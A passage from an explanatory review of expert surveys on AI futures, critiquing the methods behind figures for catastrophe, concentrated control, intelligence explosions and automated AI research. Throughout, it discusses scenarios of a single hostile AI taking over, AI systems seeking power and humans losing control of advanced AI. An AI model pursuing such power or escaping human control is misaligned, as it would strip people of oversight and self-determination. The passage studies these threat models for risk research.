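| Bensinger's median, Clarke and colleagues' median share | 30% | 10% to 12.5% | 3% to 3.75% |
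| Clarke and colleagues' medians | 10% | 10% to 12.5% | 1% to 1.25% |
| Clarke and colleagues' means | 23% | 16% | 3.7% |
| Bensinger's mean, share without war and misuse | 40% | 21% | 8.5% |

The last row leaves out war and deliberate misuse to match Bensinger's question, which was about AIs that don't do what their operators want and so excluded most wars and deliberate misuse. "Superintelligence" then has 16 of the remaining 75 points, or 21%. The wording differs in other ways too. One of Bensinger's respondents gave 50% but said that about 15% would be right on a narrower reading of the question, and readers disagreed about whether losing a tenth of the future's value would count as "drastically less".

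Oddly, the narrower question got the higher answers, perhaps partly because of who replied. Five of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation were from MIRI, and their median answer was 70%. In the other survey, one of 43 was from MIRI. But Bensinger's median was still 26% without MIRI and the people who named no employer. The format may also have mattered, since Clarke and his colleagues offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%.

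Multiplying two medians also doesn't generally give the median of the products. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, 30% and 90%, and that the shares they give to a single AI are, in some order, 5%, 10% and 60%. The medians are 30% and 10%, with a product of 3%. If the person at 5% gives a share of 10%, the person at 30% a share of 60% and the person at 90% a share of 5%, their overall probabilities are 0.5%, 18% and 4.5%, and the median is 4.5%. If the last two swap shares, the median is 1.5%. We would need individual answers to know which case is closer, but the two groups of respondents were different, so their answers can't be paired. Multiplying means is more reliable, because the result is exact when the two answers are uncorrelated. The 3.7% in the third row is therefore the best supported of the four figures, though even there the share comes only from people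 who felt able to judge the scenario.

None of these figures is the probability of a unipolar outcome. They leave out dominance by a company or government with an obedient AI, by a benevolent AI system, or by a world government founded by treaty, as well as the slow single-AI takeover that Kokotajlo described. Most importantly, the survey didn't ask who would hold power if there was no catastrophe, which the median respondent thought was by far the more likely case.

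Two researchers could have given Clarke, Carlier and Schuett the same answers and still disagreed widely about whether one actor will end up dominant. Both might give 30% to a catastrophe and a tenth of that to a single hostile AI. If one expects several powers to persist in every other future, her probability of a unipolar outcome is 3%. The other might agree about the catastrophes but think that if things go well, there is an 80% chance that one actor will end up dominant. Her probability is then 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 59%, close to the LessWrong average of 62% for a single AGI or project gaining a decisive advantage.

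## What did the 2022 survey of AI scenarios find about concentrated control?

The 2021 survey of safety researchers covered only futures in which AI had caused a catastrophe. In the spring of 2022, Kyle Kilian dropped that condition and asked people how widely advanced AI would spread. *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) reports the average likelihood respondents gave each outcome. Several leading companies keeping pace with each other scored 66 out of 100, AI that anyone can use scored 49, and control by one organisation scored 38. Respondents expected control by one organisation to have the greatest impact on society and security, at 75 out of 100.

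The 38 looks like a 38% chance of concentrated control, but respondents rated each option independently, and the three likelihoods add up to 153.

### How the survey worked

Kilian was a graduate student who needed the data for a master's thesis. All three researchers listed their affiliation as the National Intelligence University, which teaches staff of the American intelligence agencies. They first posted their paper online on 6 November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, and the journal *Futures* published it in August 2023.

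They wanted scenarios, and they used a method called general morphological analysis to generate them. An analyst splits a problem into separate questions ("dimensions"), lists the possible answers to each ("conditions") and examines how the answers combine. Usually a small group of experts does this by discussion. The surveyors thought the future of AI too controversial for one small group, so they collected ratings from many people instead. They proceeded as follows:

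1. They chose 14 dimensions, including how capable AI becomes, who develops it first, how strong international governance is and how widely AI spreads. Each had three or four conditions.
2. Respondents rated how likely each condition was, on a five-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". A separate set of questions was about its impact if it happened.
3. The surveyors converted the phrases into numbers and averaged them for each condition.
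4. They paired conditions from different dimensions, removed inconsistent pairs and averaged the scores of the two conditions in each remaining pair.
5. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar numbers, sorted 1,120 pairs into four groups, and the surveyors wrote a scenario around each group.

The survey lists the number of conditions as 47, but its own arithmetic implies 46. Its total of 15,116,544 possible combinations is based on four dimensions with four conditions each and ten with three, which makes 46 conditions (4 × 4 + 10 × 3). The discrepancy doesn't affect the findings on concentrated control.

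In the fourth step, the surveyors averaged the likelihood scores. AI with general human-level ability scored 51 and a competitive takeoff scored 55, so the pair scored 53. If these scores were probabilities, the chance of both could be at most 51%, because two things can't be more likely to happen together than the less likely one is to happen at all. The average is adequate for sorting conditions into more and less plausible groups, which is all the method requires.

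The 2022 survey placed concentrated control in a scenario called "Emergence", in which a non-Western state or its companies reach advanced AI before 2042, during an arms race, and keep it inside protected programmes. The survey describes this scenario as the least likely of its four and the one with the greatest consequences.

### Who answered

To find respondents, Kilian and colleagues listed universities and research groups with programmes on AI risk, AI companies with safety teams, and organisations that study existential risk. They also approached published AI researchers, professors who knew machine learning, and risk analysts, and advertised on AI alignment forums and at conferences, including one on existential risk at Stanford. They received 79 sets of likelihood ratings and 42 sets of impact ratings, and they acknowledge a strong Western bias.

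The surveyors suggest that fewer people rated impact because it required more speculation and value judgements. The format probably contributed too. Kilian, who posted on LessWrong as Kakili, told readers he had a long version covering both ratings and a shorter, easier one covering only likelihood. If nobody sent in two forms, at least 37 of the people who rated likelihood did not rate impact. The 38 and the 75 for concentrated control therefore come from partly different groups.

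Forum readers could join the survey through a link. *Request for Assistance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered two online versions, and on 27 April *AI Alternative Futures* (2022) invited LessWrong readers to take part. Nobody knows how many people saw these invitations, so there is no response rate to compare with the 2021 survey's 56%. The sample falls between that survey's hand-picked specialists and the self-selected readers of a forum poll.

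To tell experts from enthusiasts, Kilian asked respondents to rate their own familiarity with AI safety and with AI governance. A keen forum reader might claim to be very familiar with AI safety, while an engineer at a leading lab who had never worked on it might not. The averages that Kilian and colleagues give for the distribution of AI combine all respondents, so the average of 38 doesn't show whether experts thought concentrated control more or less likely than enthusiasts did. For example, 40 experts averaging 30 and 39 enthusiasts averaging 46 produce a combined average of about 38, and so would the same groups with their averages swapped.

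### What counted as concentrated

On the Google form for likelihood, Kilian asked how widely distributed the development of advanced AI would be, and how accessible. He described the three options like this:

- Widely distributed: people build advanced AI in the open and share it, and doing so takes few resources.
- Moderate: a "multipolar outcome", in which several big companies stay level with each other.
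- Concentrated: a single organisation builds one or more powerful systems and has "a significant lead" over everyone else.

The results relabeled the three options "decentralized", "multipolar" and "centralized". Respondents could consult a separate sheet, *Definitions for Conditions*, or fill in a spreadsheet called *AI Alternative Futures* instead of the form. The form, the sheet and the spreadsheet each described the third option differently.

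| Where the description appears | Concentrated control |
|---|---|
| Google form | One organisation develops a powerful system and has a significant lead |
| Spreadsheet | One group or system has advanced AI |
| Definitions sheet, and the appendix to the published survey | One lab or government programme discovers the system and keeps it to itself |
| Discussion of the results | A small group or a solitary system discovers advanced AI and a protected programme keeps it |

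The Google form's description would cover a lab with a two-year lead that sells its model to anyone who pays, but the definitions sheet's would not. A secret government programme only a month ahead of its rivals would fit the definitions sheet better than the form. The spreadsheet's phrase "one group or system" is vague enough to cover both.

These descriptions concern who has advanced AI when it arrives, not who holds power afterwards, so none of them amounts to a unipolar outcome. A respondent who expected a lead as short-lived as the American nuclear monopoly could rate concentrated control as very likely and still predict a multipolar world. Most respondents rated "multipolar" highly, but someone could do so while expecting several companies to develop advanced AI side by side and one of them to defeat the rest later.

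The options also leave gaps. In the definitions sheet, the multipolar option requires leading companies in several countries to have comparable technology. Three American companies with comparable technology would fit neither that description nor the one for concentrated control, although they would count as multipolar on the Google form.

Control can also be concentrated among a few actors. In a separate part of the survey, on how competition over AI would develop, respondents gave more than 60 to "monopolization", in which technology giants buy up smaller companies and talent and gain influence over governments. They apparently expected a handful of very powerful firms rather than a single one. The same pattern appears in "Accelerating Change", a scenario the surveyors considered among the more plausible, in which AI monopolies replace nation states as the dominant powers. The 38 is therefore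 little reassurance for anyone worried about how much power AI gives to big companies.

### Which version produced the numbers

The published averages probably combine answers to several versions of the survey, because Kilian revised it while it was running. In *Scenario mapping advanced AI risk request for participation*, a later call on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he had changed some of the language and framing since his previous post and that the survey now had 13 dimensions and 43 conditions. He later told LessWrong readers that he had no preference between the versions and that any data would help.

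The labels in the results also suggest that the likelihoods come mainly from the Google form for likelihood and the spreadsheet, while the published appendix reproduces the definitions sheet. Respondents' favourite option for the arrival of high-level AI was "20-40 years". The form and the spreadsheet both use that range, but the definitions sheet and the appendix have "20 to 50 years". The definitions sheet also mistakenly defines both "less than 20 years" and "greater than 50 years" as high-level AI arriving before 2040.

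At least one option changed its name between the questionnaire and the results. The Google form offered "high narrow" AI, meaning systems at or above human level in most tasks but each confined to its own field. Kilian and colleagues report a score of 66 for this option under the name "AI ecology", which they define as a fast-developing ecosystem of interacting AI systems and agents. The new name has some basis, since the definitions sheet mentioned a mix of agents and services, but many respondents may have been rating a collection of specialised tools. The surveyors list "confidence in multiagent environments" among their main results, and the part of that finding based on this score is weaker than it looks. The score for concentrated control doesn't have this problem, since every version of that option has one lab or group at the centre.

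### From scores to shares

The simplest way to turn the likelihoods into something like probabilities is to divide each by their total of 153.

| Option | Likelihood | Share after rescaling | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolar, among leading companies | 66 | 43% | 56 |
| Decentralised, open to everyone | 49 | 32% | 40 |
| Centralised, in one organisation | 38 | 25% | 75 |
| Total | 153 | 100% | – |

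The calculation for concentrated control is 38 / 153 = 0.248. It relies on two doubtful assumptions, that exactly one of the three futures will happen and that respondents exaggerated all three by the same proportion.

The first reading conflicts with Kilian's instructions, which told respondents that many of the conditions overlapped and were not mutually exclusive. A respondent might expect one lab to be far ahead in 2040, several companies to catch up by 2045 and open versions to follow by 2050. She could consistently rate all three options as likely, giving a total of 200 or more. The 38 could then be a reasonable estimate of the chance that one organisation is in the lead at some point, and dividing it by the total of 153 would make the estimate worse.

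The high total seems to come from the rating format itself, and overlap between the options is probably not the main reason. The question on when advanced AI will first arrive had three options that hardly overlap, yet their ratings exceeded 100 by just as much. They were 42 for under 20 years, 66 for 20 to 40 years and 43 for over 40, a total of 151.

Suppose the surveyors scored each phrase at the middle of its band on the scale they cite, which gives 75.5 for "likely", 50.5 for "even chance" and 25.5 for "unlikely". A respondent who calls a multipolar distribution likely, open access an even chance and concentrated control unlikely then has a total of 151.5, almost exactly the average. Her ranking is sensible, but even the lowest figures in the three bands, 61%, 41% and 11%, add up to 113%, so no set of probabilities for three exclusive futures could match her answers.

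The second assumption, that respondents exaggerated every option proportionally, matters because other corrections are equally defensible. Respondents might instead have added a fixed amount to each option. Subtracting a third of the excess 53 points from each score leaves 48%, 31% and 20%. This puts concentrated control at 20% instead of the 25% from the proportional correction, and we can't tell from the averages which is more accurate.

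The number of options matters even more. Respondents gave an average of about 50 per option to both distribution and timing, and 47 to the four takeoff speeds, so they do not seem to have lowered their ratings much when there were more options. If Kilian had split concentrated control into "one company" and "one government" and each had scored 38, the total would have been 191 and their combined share would have been 40% (76 / 191), with no change in anyone's beliefs. Adding a fourth option for "something else" would instead have reduced the share of concentrated control.

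Rescaling the averages also gives more weight to people who rate everything highly. Suppose one respondent scores the three options 90, 90 and 20, and another scores them 10, 10 and 60, with concentrated control last. Concentrated control gets 10% of the first person's total and 75% of the second's, an average of 42.5%. Averaging the scores first gives 50, 50 and 40, which lowers its share to 29%. We would need the individual answers, not just the published averages, to work out how much this affects the 25%.

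So 38 is too high if respondents were judging mutually exclusive futures, and 25 depends on a correction they never endorsed. The order of the three options is more reliable because it stays the same under both corrections. The 28-point gap between the multipolar and centralised options is also large enough that modest changes in scoring would be unlikely to reverse their order.

Surveyors can avoid the problem by asking for a probability distribution. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts spread their probability for each risk over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, so an expert who raises the probability of one level has to lower another. If Kilian had asked for a distribution, there would be no need to rescale, but his questionnaire would have taken longer than the ten minutes he promised.

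### Two scales on one form

The Google form gave two different sets of percentages for the same phrases, one in the opening instructions and another directly above the first question.

| Answer | Opening instructions | Above the first question |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5% to 20% | 0% to 10% |
| Unlikely | 20% to 40% | 11% to 40% |
| Even chance | 40% to 60% | 41% to 60% |
| Likely | 60% to 80% | 61% to 90% |
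| Very likely | 80% to 95% | 91% to 100% |

The first set also appears in *Scenario Mapping*, an early version of the survey on SurveyMonkey. The second, which is the one Kilian and colleagues cite, comes from the *Risk Management Toolkit*, a guide to managing risk in purchasing programmes by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government.

Someone who put the chance of concentrated control at 15% would choose "very unlikely" by the first set and "unlikely" by the second. Using the midpoints of the MITRE bands, the surveyors would record that same belief as either 5 or 25.5. Similarly, they could record a belief of 85% as either 95.5 or 75.5. MITRE advises that the percentages needn't be exact as long as the group estimates every risk consistently, but respondents here had no consistent scale to follow.

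The choice of scale probably has only a modest effect on the averages. If two people in a group of ten think concentrated control very unlikely, four unlikely, two an even chance and two likely, the average is 36.4 using the MITRE midpoints and 38.5 using those of the other scale. The choice of scale matters much less than the choice between 38 and 25, but it is another reason not to treat a difference of a few points as meaningful.

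### What the impact score means

The impact scale is harder to interpret than the likelihood scale. On a separate impact form, respondents rated each condition's effect on stability, safety or security from "greatly increase" to "greatly decrease". Kilian asked them to rank the conditions within each question from least bad to worst, even if they thought all of them were bad. An impact score of 75 for concentrated control therefore shows that respondents considered it worse than the other two distributions, but not how bad they thought it would be.

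If the scale runs evenly from a great increase in security at 0 to a great decrease at 100, then 50 means no effect. On this reading, the 56 for a multipolar distribution is close to neutral and the 40 for open access is a slight benefit. But the question in the published appendix is simpler, and is about the "overall impact" on society and security. With that wording, 40 would seem to mean a moderate disturbance and 0 none.

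Concentrated control ranks highest under both readings, by 19 points. This fits the fear of a bad singleton, though respondents had several other reasons to worry about one lab being ahead, including an arms race to catch up with it. They also rated AI systems seeking power or influence at 65 for likelihood and 84 for impact, so their doubts about a single controller did not come from confidence that AI would be safe.

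### A premise and a disclaimer

Kilian told respondents to assume that AI could reach "radically transformative abilities" this century and that no other catastrophe would interrupt its development. They were also told to assume that AI could improve itself recursively, with each improvement helping it make the next. The score of 38 is therefore conditional, like most figures on this subject. Self-improvement is one of the main reasons to expect a leading project to pull away from its rivals, so if this assumption had any effect on the answers, it probably raised the score for concentrated control. People who doubt that AI can improve itself might have given a lower score.

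It is unclear how many respondents kept to the premise that AI will transform the world and improve itself. Two of the conditions they had to rate were AI remaining about as capable as it was in 2022 and a slow takeoff with little or no self-improvement, and both are hard to rate under that premise. The time frame was also loose. Kilian's heading gave an uncertain year between 2030 and 2100, his explanation mentioned 2030 to 2070, and he then asked people not to treat 2070 as a cutoff.

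Kilian acknowledged the limits of the numbers. The form's instructions describe the project as "not about prediction or forecast, nor statistics", and *Scenario Mapping* asked people to think of plausibility more than probability. Two incompatible futures can both be quite plausible, which is one more reason the total exceeds 100. On LessWrong, Kilian called his survey "rather ambiguous" and joked that he was getting a PhD in what not to do with surveys.

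A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that Kilian would collect vague guesses, because the right answers depend on details the options left out. For example, a fast takeoff that everyone sees coming is very different from one that surprises the world. Kilian replied that he needed only rough categories of more and less plausible conditions, but said he would not ask about likelihood again because it made people think of probabilities.

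Kilian and colleagues interpret their results as a decline, compared with earlier surveys, in the belief that a single institution or research group will discover and control advanced AI. They suggest that researchers are finding flaws in the standard arguments about AI risk. But their single round of ratings can't show a decline, because earlier surveys did not ask the same kind of people the same question. The 2021 survey is better evidence of a shift, because most of its respondents said they had lowered their estimates for a takeover by one AI. However, those were estimates of the share of catastrophes that such a takeover would account for, not of who would build advanced AI first.

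## What have researchers said about an intelligence explosion?

Kilian told his respondents to assume that AI could improve itself. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts instead asked authors at leading AI conferences to judge the standard argument that such improvement would create a feedback loop and lead to an intelligence explosion. Each time, the median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being right. None of the results AI Impacts has published from these surveys concerns how many companies, states or AI systems would hold power afterwards.

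### The three questions

The 2016 and 2022 surveys went to researchers who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received responses from 738 people, or 17% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which expanded to six publication venues and received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate.

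To keep the questionnaire short, the surveyors gave each 2023 participant only one of three questions about an intelligence explosion, so about 300 people answered each:

- The argument: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technology, including AI itself, and in less than five years this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct".
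- Faster technology: assuming that HLMI exists, how likely is the global rate of technological improvement to increase dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years and within thirty?
- Far better machines: assuming that HLMI exists, how likely are machines to be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years and within thirty?

A tenfold increase would fit a decade of technological progress into a year. Only the first question has a five-year limit, and the five years begin when AI does nearly all research, which may not be when HLMI arrives.

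### An even chance, with opinions spread across the scale

The answers to the first question hardly changed in seven years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) and the 2022 results report them in full.

| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | 2016 (232 people) | 2022 (386 people) | 2023 (299 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
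| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |

The median answer is "about even" in every survey, but only about a fifth to a quarter of respondents chose it. In 2023 the four lowest answers each drew between 20% and 24% of respondents, so the middle half ranged from "unlikely" to "likely". A summary of that year's result could sound encouraging or discouraging for the argument, because 53% of respondents gave it at least an even chance and 71% gave it an even chance or less.

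The share of researchers who called the intelligence explosion argument likely or quite likely was 29% in 2016, 33% in 2022 and 29% in 2023. With 300 respondents, a share of this size has a margin of error of about five points, so these figures show little sign of a trend. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive did change, however. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast for an even chance of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

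These answers are hard to convert into a probability of an explosion because the argument is only that the loop "could" make progress ten times faster. A respondent might think that very likely to be true and still think the speed-up improbable, for example because of regulation or a shortage of chips. Another might accept the feedback loop but think a tenfold speed-up would take twenty years, and would have to decide whether that makes the argument "broadly correct".

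### How soon after human-level AI

The other two questions avoid this problem because they ask directly for a probability. Their medians are even more stable.

| Median probability | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Machines vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
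| Machines vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Between 213 and 225 people answered each of these in 2016, 339 or 371 in 2022, and 281 to 298 in 2023.

The median answers to the speed-up question imply a 60% chance that the speed-up comes between two and thirty years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 20% chance that it comes later or never. This is mostly a forecast of a slow takeoff. The median chance that machines vastly better than people arrive within two years of HLMI is only 10%, which would make the chance of a fast takeoff at most 10%. Grace and colleagues concluded that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it a substantial probability.

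Within two years, respondents gave a 20% chance of a tenfold speed-up in technology but only a 10% chance of vastly better machines. The two answers are compatible, since machines that merely match human researchers could speed up technology if people ran millions of them. But the question about better machines also counts machines that are "vastly cheaper", such as one that is as good as a human scientist at a hundredth of the cost. Respondents who noticed this had little reason to give a figure as low as 10%, so many people were probably thinking only of ability.

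An intelligence explosion could also begin before HLMI, which includes physical tasks such as surgery and electrical wiring. A company could have AI that outperforms all its researchers years before anyone has a robot that can wire a house. If an explosion began then, it might produce HLMI, and machines would far surpass human level soon after reaching it. A respondent who expected this order should have given a high answer for two years. The low medians suggest that few expected it, or that few thought about whether the explosion or HLMI would come first.

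### What researchers think drives progress

AI Impacts also asked questions that bear on an intelligence explosion without mentioning it. Respondents estimated how much less AI would have progressed over the previous decade if one of its inputs had been scarcer. In 2022, the median estimate was 25% less progress with half the researcher effort, and 60% less if the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20.

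An intelligence explosion depends on replacing human research effort with a much larger amount of AI effort, so the first of these estimates gives some indication of how well that would work. If progress is proportional to effort raised to some power *a*, and halving effort leaves 75% of the progress, then 0.5^*a* = 0.75 and *a* is about 0.42. Effort would then have to grow by a factor of 10^(1/*a*), or roughly 250, to make progress ten times faster. The median answer in 2016, a loss of 30%, gives a factor of about 90.

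This extrapolates a long way from a question about halving and holds every other input fixed. Grace and colleagues also found suspiciously many answers of 0% and 100% to these questions in 2023, which suggests that some people misunderstood the questions. Still, the extrapolation shows how a researcher could believe that AI will do all the research and yet doubt that progress will be ten times faster. Copies of an AI researcher might supply 250 times the effort, but they would need hardware to run on and to test their ideas. Respondents thought that cheap hardware had mattered more than the number of researchers.

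### What AI Impacts did not ask

All three questions are about the pace of technology or the ability of machines. The speed-up question is about the "global" rate of improvement, which could rise tenfold whether one laboratory is in the lead or fifty are.

The closest items come from the 2023 round, in which 1,345 participants rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these participants, 73% thought authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 71% thought the same of AI worsening inequality by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals. Both scenarios involve concentrated power, but neither requires a single dominant actor. For example, thirty governments could each use AI to control their own populations. The same share, 73%, were concerned about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful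 tools, a scenario in which power spreads too widely. Grace and colleagues note that a high rating could mean that respondents considered a scenario likely, disastrous, or both.

Respondents also judged whether at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median below an even chance. This result doesn't indicate how many systems might succeed in gaining power. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that humans would lose control of advanced AI and so become extinct or permanently disempowered, but that question covered a takeover by one system as well as a takeover by thousands.

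A fourth round of the survey may change these findings. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote that she had run this round in 2024 and that its results were coming soon. She also wrote that she had kept the questions almost identical from year to year to measure changes. This makes the stable answers above credible, but it also makes a new question about dominance less likely.

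### Earlier surveys

AI Impacts took its two-year and thirty-year periods from Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013. The survey's 170 respondents came from four groups: the most-cited authors in AI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the paper on the survey, reports a median probability of 10% that machines would greatly surpass humans within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and 75% within thirty.

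Müller and Bostrom's 75% is well above the 50% to 60% that AI Impacts found, and the mix of respondents probably explains most of the gap. More than 40% of the answers came from the two conferences on general intelligence, where the median for thirty years was 90%. Among the most-cited authors it was 50%, the same as in AI Impacts' 2016 round. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) also used a more demanding definition of HLMI, partly because the surveyors feared that people had taken the earlier definition to mean a fairly low level of performance. A lower starting point leaves further to go, so this difference should have made Müller and Bostrom's respondents less confident about thirty years.

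A few small surveys at AI conferences had already included a question about who would build the first human-level system, for example a company or a military. That question is closer to the issue of dominance than anything in AI Impacts' results, though the first builder might not stay ahead.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions, thought explosive economic growth much less likely than AI experts did. Explosive growth is a harder test than the one AI Impacts set, because new inventions raise output only once people have built and adopted them. A forecaster could therefore expect much faster research and still doubt explosive growth. In a later pilot, METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters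 what would follow from several hypothetical results in tests of AI's research ability. The aim was to find out whether the two groups disagree about how capable AI will be or about what that capability would lead to.

### Interviews about automated AI research

Interviews can capture people's reasons for a view, which a survey with five answer options cannot. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or non-profits. Two earlier interview studies, of eight and five researchers, focused on what AI could do and what would hold it back.

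Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described similar paths, in which AI becomes an excellent programmer, then handles parts of research projects, and finally runs whole projects without people. They disagreed about what would happen after that. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limited computing power, and AI Impacts' respondents also considered hardware important. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since ideas are easy to generate.

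Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. Company researchers said they were confident because they had watched earlier objections fail from close up. Sceptics noted that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. One doctoral student said that raising an intelligence explosion in academic circles risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The subject was more respectable a year later, when *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its authors, along with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

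If conference authors are divided in the same way, AI Impacts' flat distribution may combine a group that finds the argument likely with one that finds it unlikely. The divide isn't absolute, though. One researcher at a leading company told Field and colleagues that self-improvement is already happening gradually, and that people wrongly imagine it will start one day.

### Would companies keep their best models to themselves?

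The interviewers also asked whether a company with an AI that speeds up AI research would release it. Of the study's questions, this one bears most directly on how many actors end up with power, because rivals can rent or imitate a public model, while a private one gives its owner an advantage that nobody else can buy.

Field and colleagues give two counts of the answers. In their abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. In their detailed results, 20 participants addressed the question clearly. Ten of them expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave a mixed answer, such as that it would vary by company. Even the ten and the six together fall short of 17. The lower count is safer to quote, and it supports the more modest conclusion that half of those who answered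 clearly expected companies to keep the models internal.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors. Ten participants said that a company has limited computing power and must choose between serving customers and doing research. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace a million dollars of researchers' salaries, in which case selling that computing to the public would be a poor use of it. Six mentioned security, including the risk that others would train cheaper models on the outputs of a public one.

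On the other side, ten participants cited financial pressure to release models. A startup founder argued that laboratories must raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue, so holding a model back is expensive. Seven thought governments might intervene, and one of them imagined the FBI raiding a company that tried to keep such a system to itself. Three doubted that any company could protect its lead for long, because employees change jobs, spies steal secrets and other people make the same discoveries.

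One participant expected companies to train a large model, keep it private and sell smaller models derived from it. The public would then see several companies with similar products but would not be able to tell how far apart their best systems were.

Participants raised power concentration as a worry in six interviews. They feared that whoever first automates AI research could then improve too quickly for anyone else to catch up, and one former employee of a leading company described a "winner-take-all" dynamic with permanent control over AI's future. The abstract lists power concentration among the concerns participants raised most often, but two others were far more common in the detailed results. Eighteen participants worried that automated research would amplify every other risk from AI, and 17 worried that AI would outpace people's ability to understand or control it.

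These counts may understate concern about power concentration, because participants chose what to bring up and the 19 who did not mention it may still have considered it a danger. Field identified the themes alone, and the researchers used an AI system, Claude, to sort participants into categories. They recruited people partly for having written about self-improvement and partly through recommendations, and they do not claim that the 25 participants represent the field.

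### Evidence on the premise

AI Impacts' respondents had to imagine AI systems doing nearly all research. In 2016, respondents asked for the chance that AI could fully automate the job of AI researcher within ten years gave a median answer of 0%. Ten years later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. It also reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. This is evidence that the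 feedback loop has begun at one company, but a doubling on well-defined tasks is still far from the tenfold acceleration of all technology in AI Impacts' question.

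## Do people who expect a fast takeoff also expect one dominant actor?

A person can expect a fast takeoff without expecting one dominant actor, or the reverse. Many people treat the two as one prediction because if AI research speeds itself up inside one company, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests it has begun to, that company may get far ahead before anyone can copy it. No known survey has measured how likely respondents think one dominant actor would be after a fast takeoff and after a slow one. The LessWrong poll of 2020 and Kilian's survey of 2022 come closest, since both included questions on takeoff and, separately, on dominance or concentrated control.

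### How speed could turn a short lead into dominance

If takeoff lasts only weeks, a project that is months ahead will finish before its rivals begin, so an ordinary head start could decide the outcome. If takeoff lasts ten years, a rival six months behind will begin with most of the gains still to come.

A lead also matters more when progress is fast. If research ran a hundred times faster than it does now, a company one year ahead would have technology that would take a century to develop at today's pace.

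The usual reply is that rivals would speed up too. If spying, hiring away staff and reverse engineering also ran a hundred times faster, keeping a one-year lead would be as hard as keeping a hundred-year lead is today. If the whole economy sped up uniformly, a single winner would be as unlikely as it is now.

A faster takeoff probably makes a single winner more likely, but nobody knows by how much. The effect depends on whether copying speeds up as much as inventing does. Suppose rivals now need six months to copy a breakthrough. If research becomes ten times faster and copying still takes six months, the leader makes five years' worth of progress at today's pace before rivals catch up with that breakthrough. If copying also becomes ten times faster, it takes about 18 days, and the leader gains only the usual six months' worth. Copying depends partly on people changing jobs and companies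 building factories, which faster AI research may not speed up much.

It is also unclear how large an advantage a project would need to become dominant. One intuition is that it would need a large share of the world's output or computing power, which is hard to get without a sudden jump in ability. History suggests that a smaller share might be enough. In 1920 Hitler had a tiny share of the world's resources, and twenty years later he was at war with much of the world. If a small advantage is enough, a slow takeoff could also produce a dominant actor.

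### Dominance after a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) is the best-known argument that one actor could dominate even after a slow takeoff. He accepted Christiano's forecast that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but he put the chance that one AI project, or one AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

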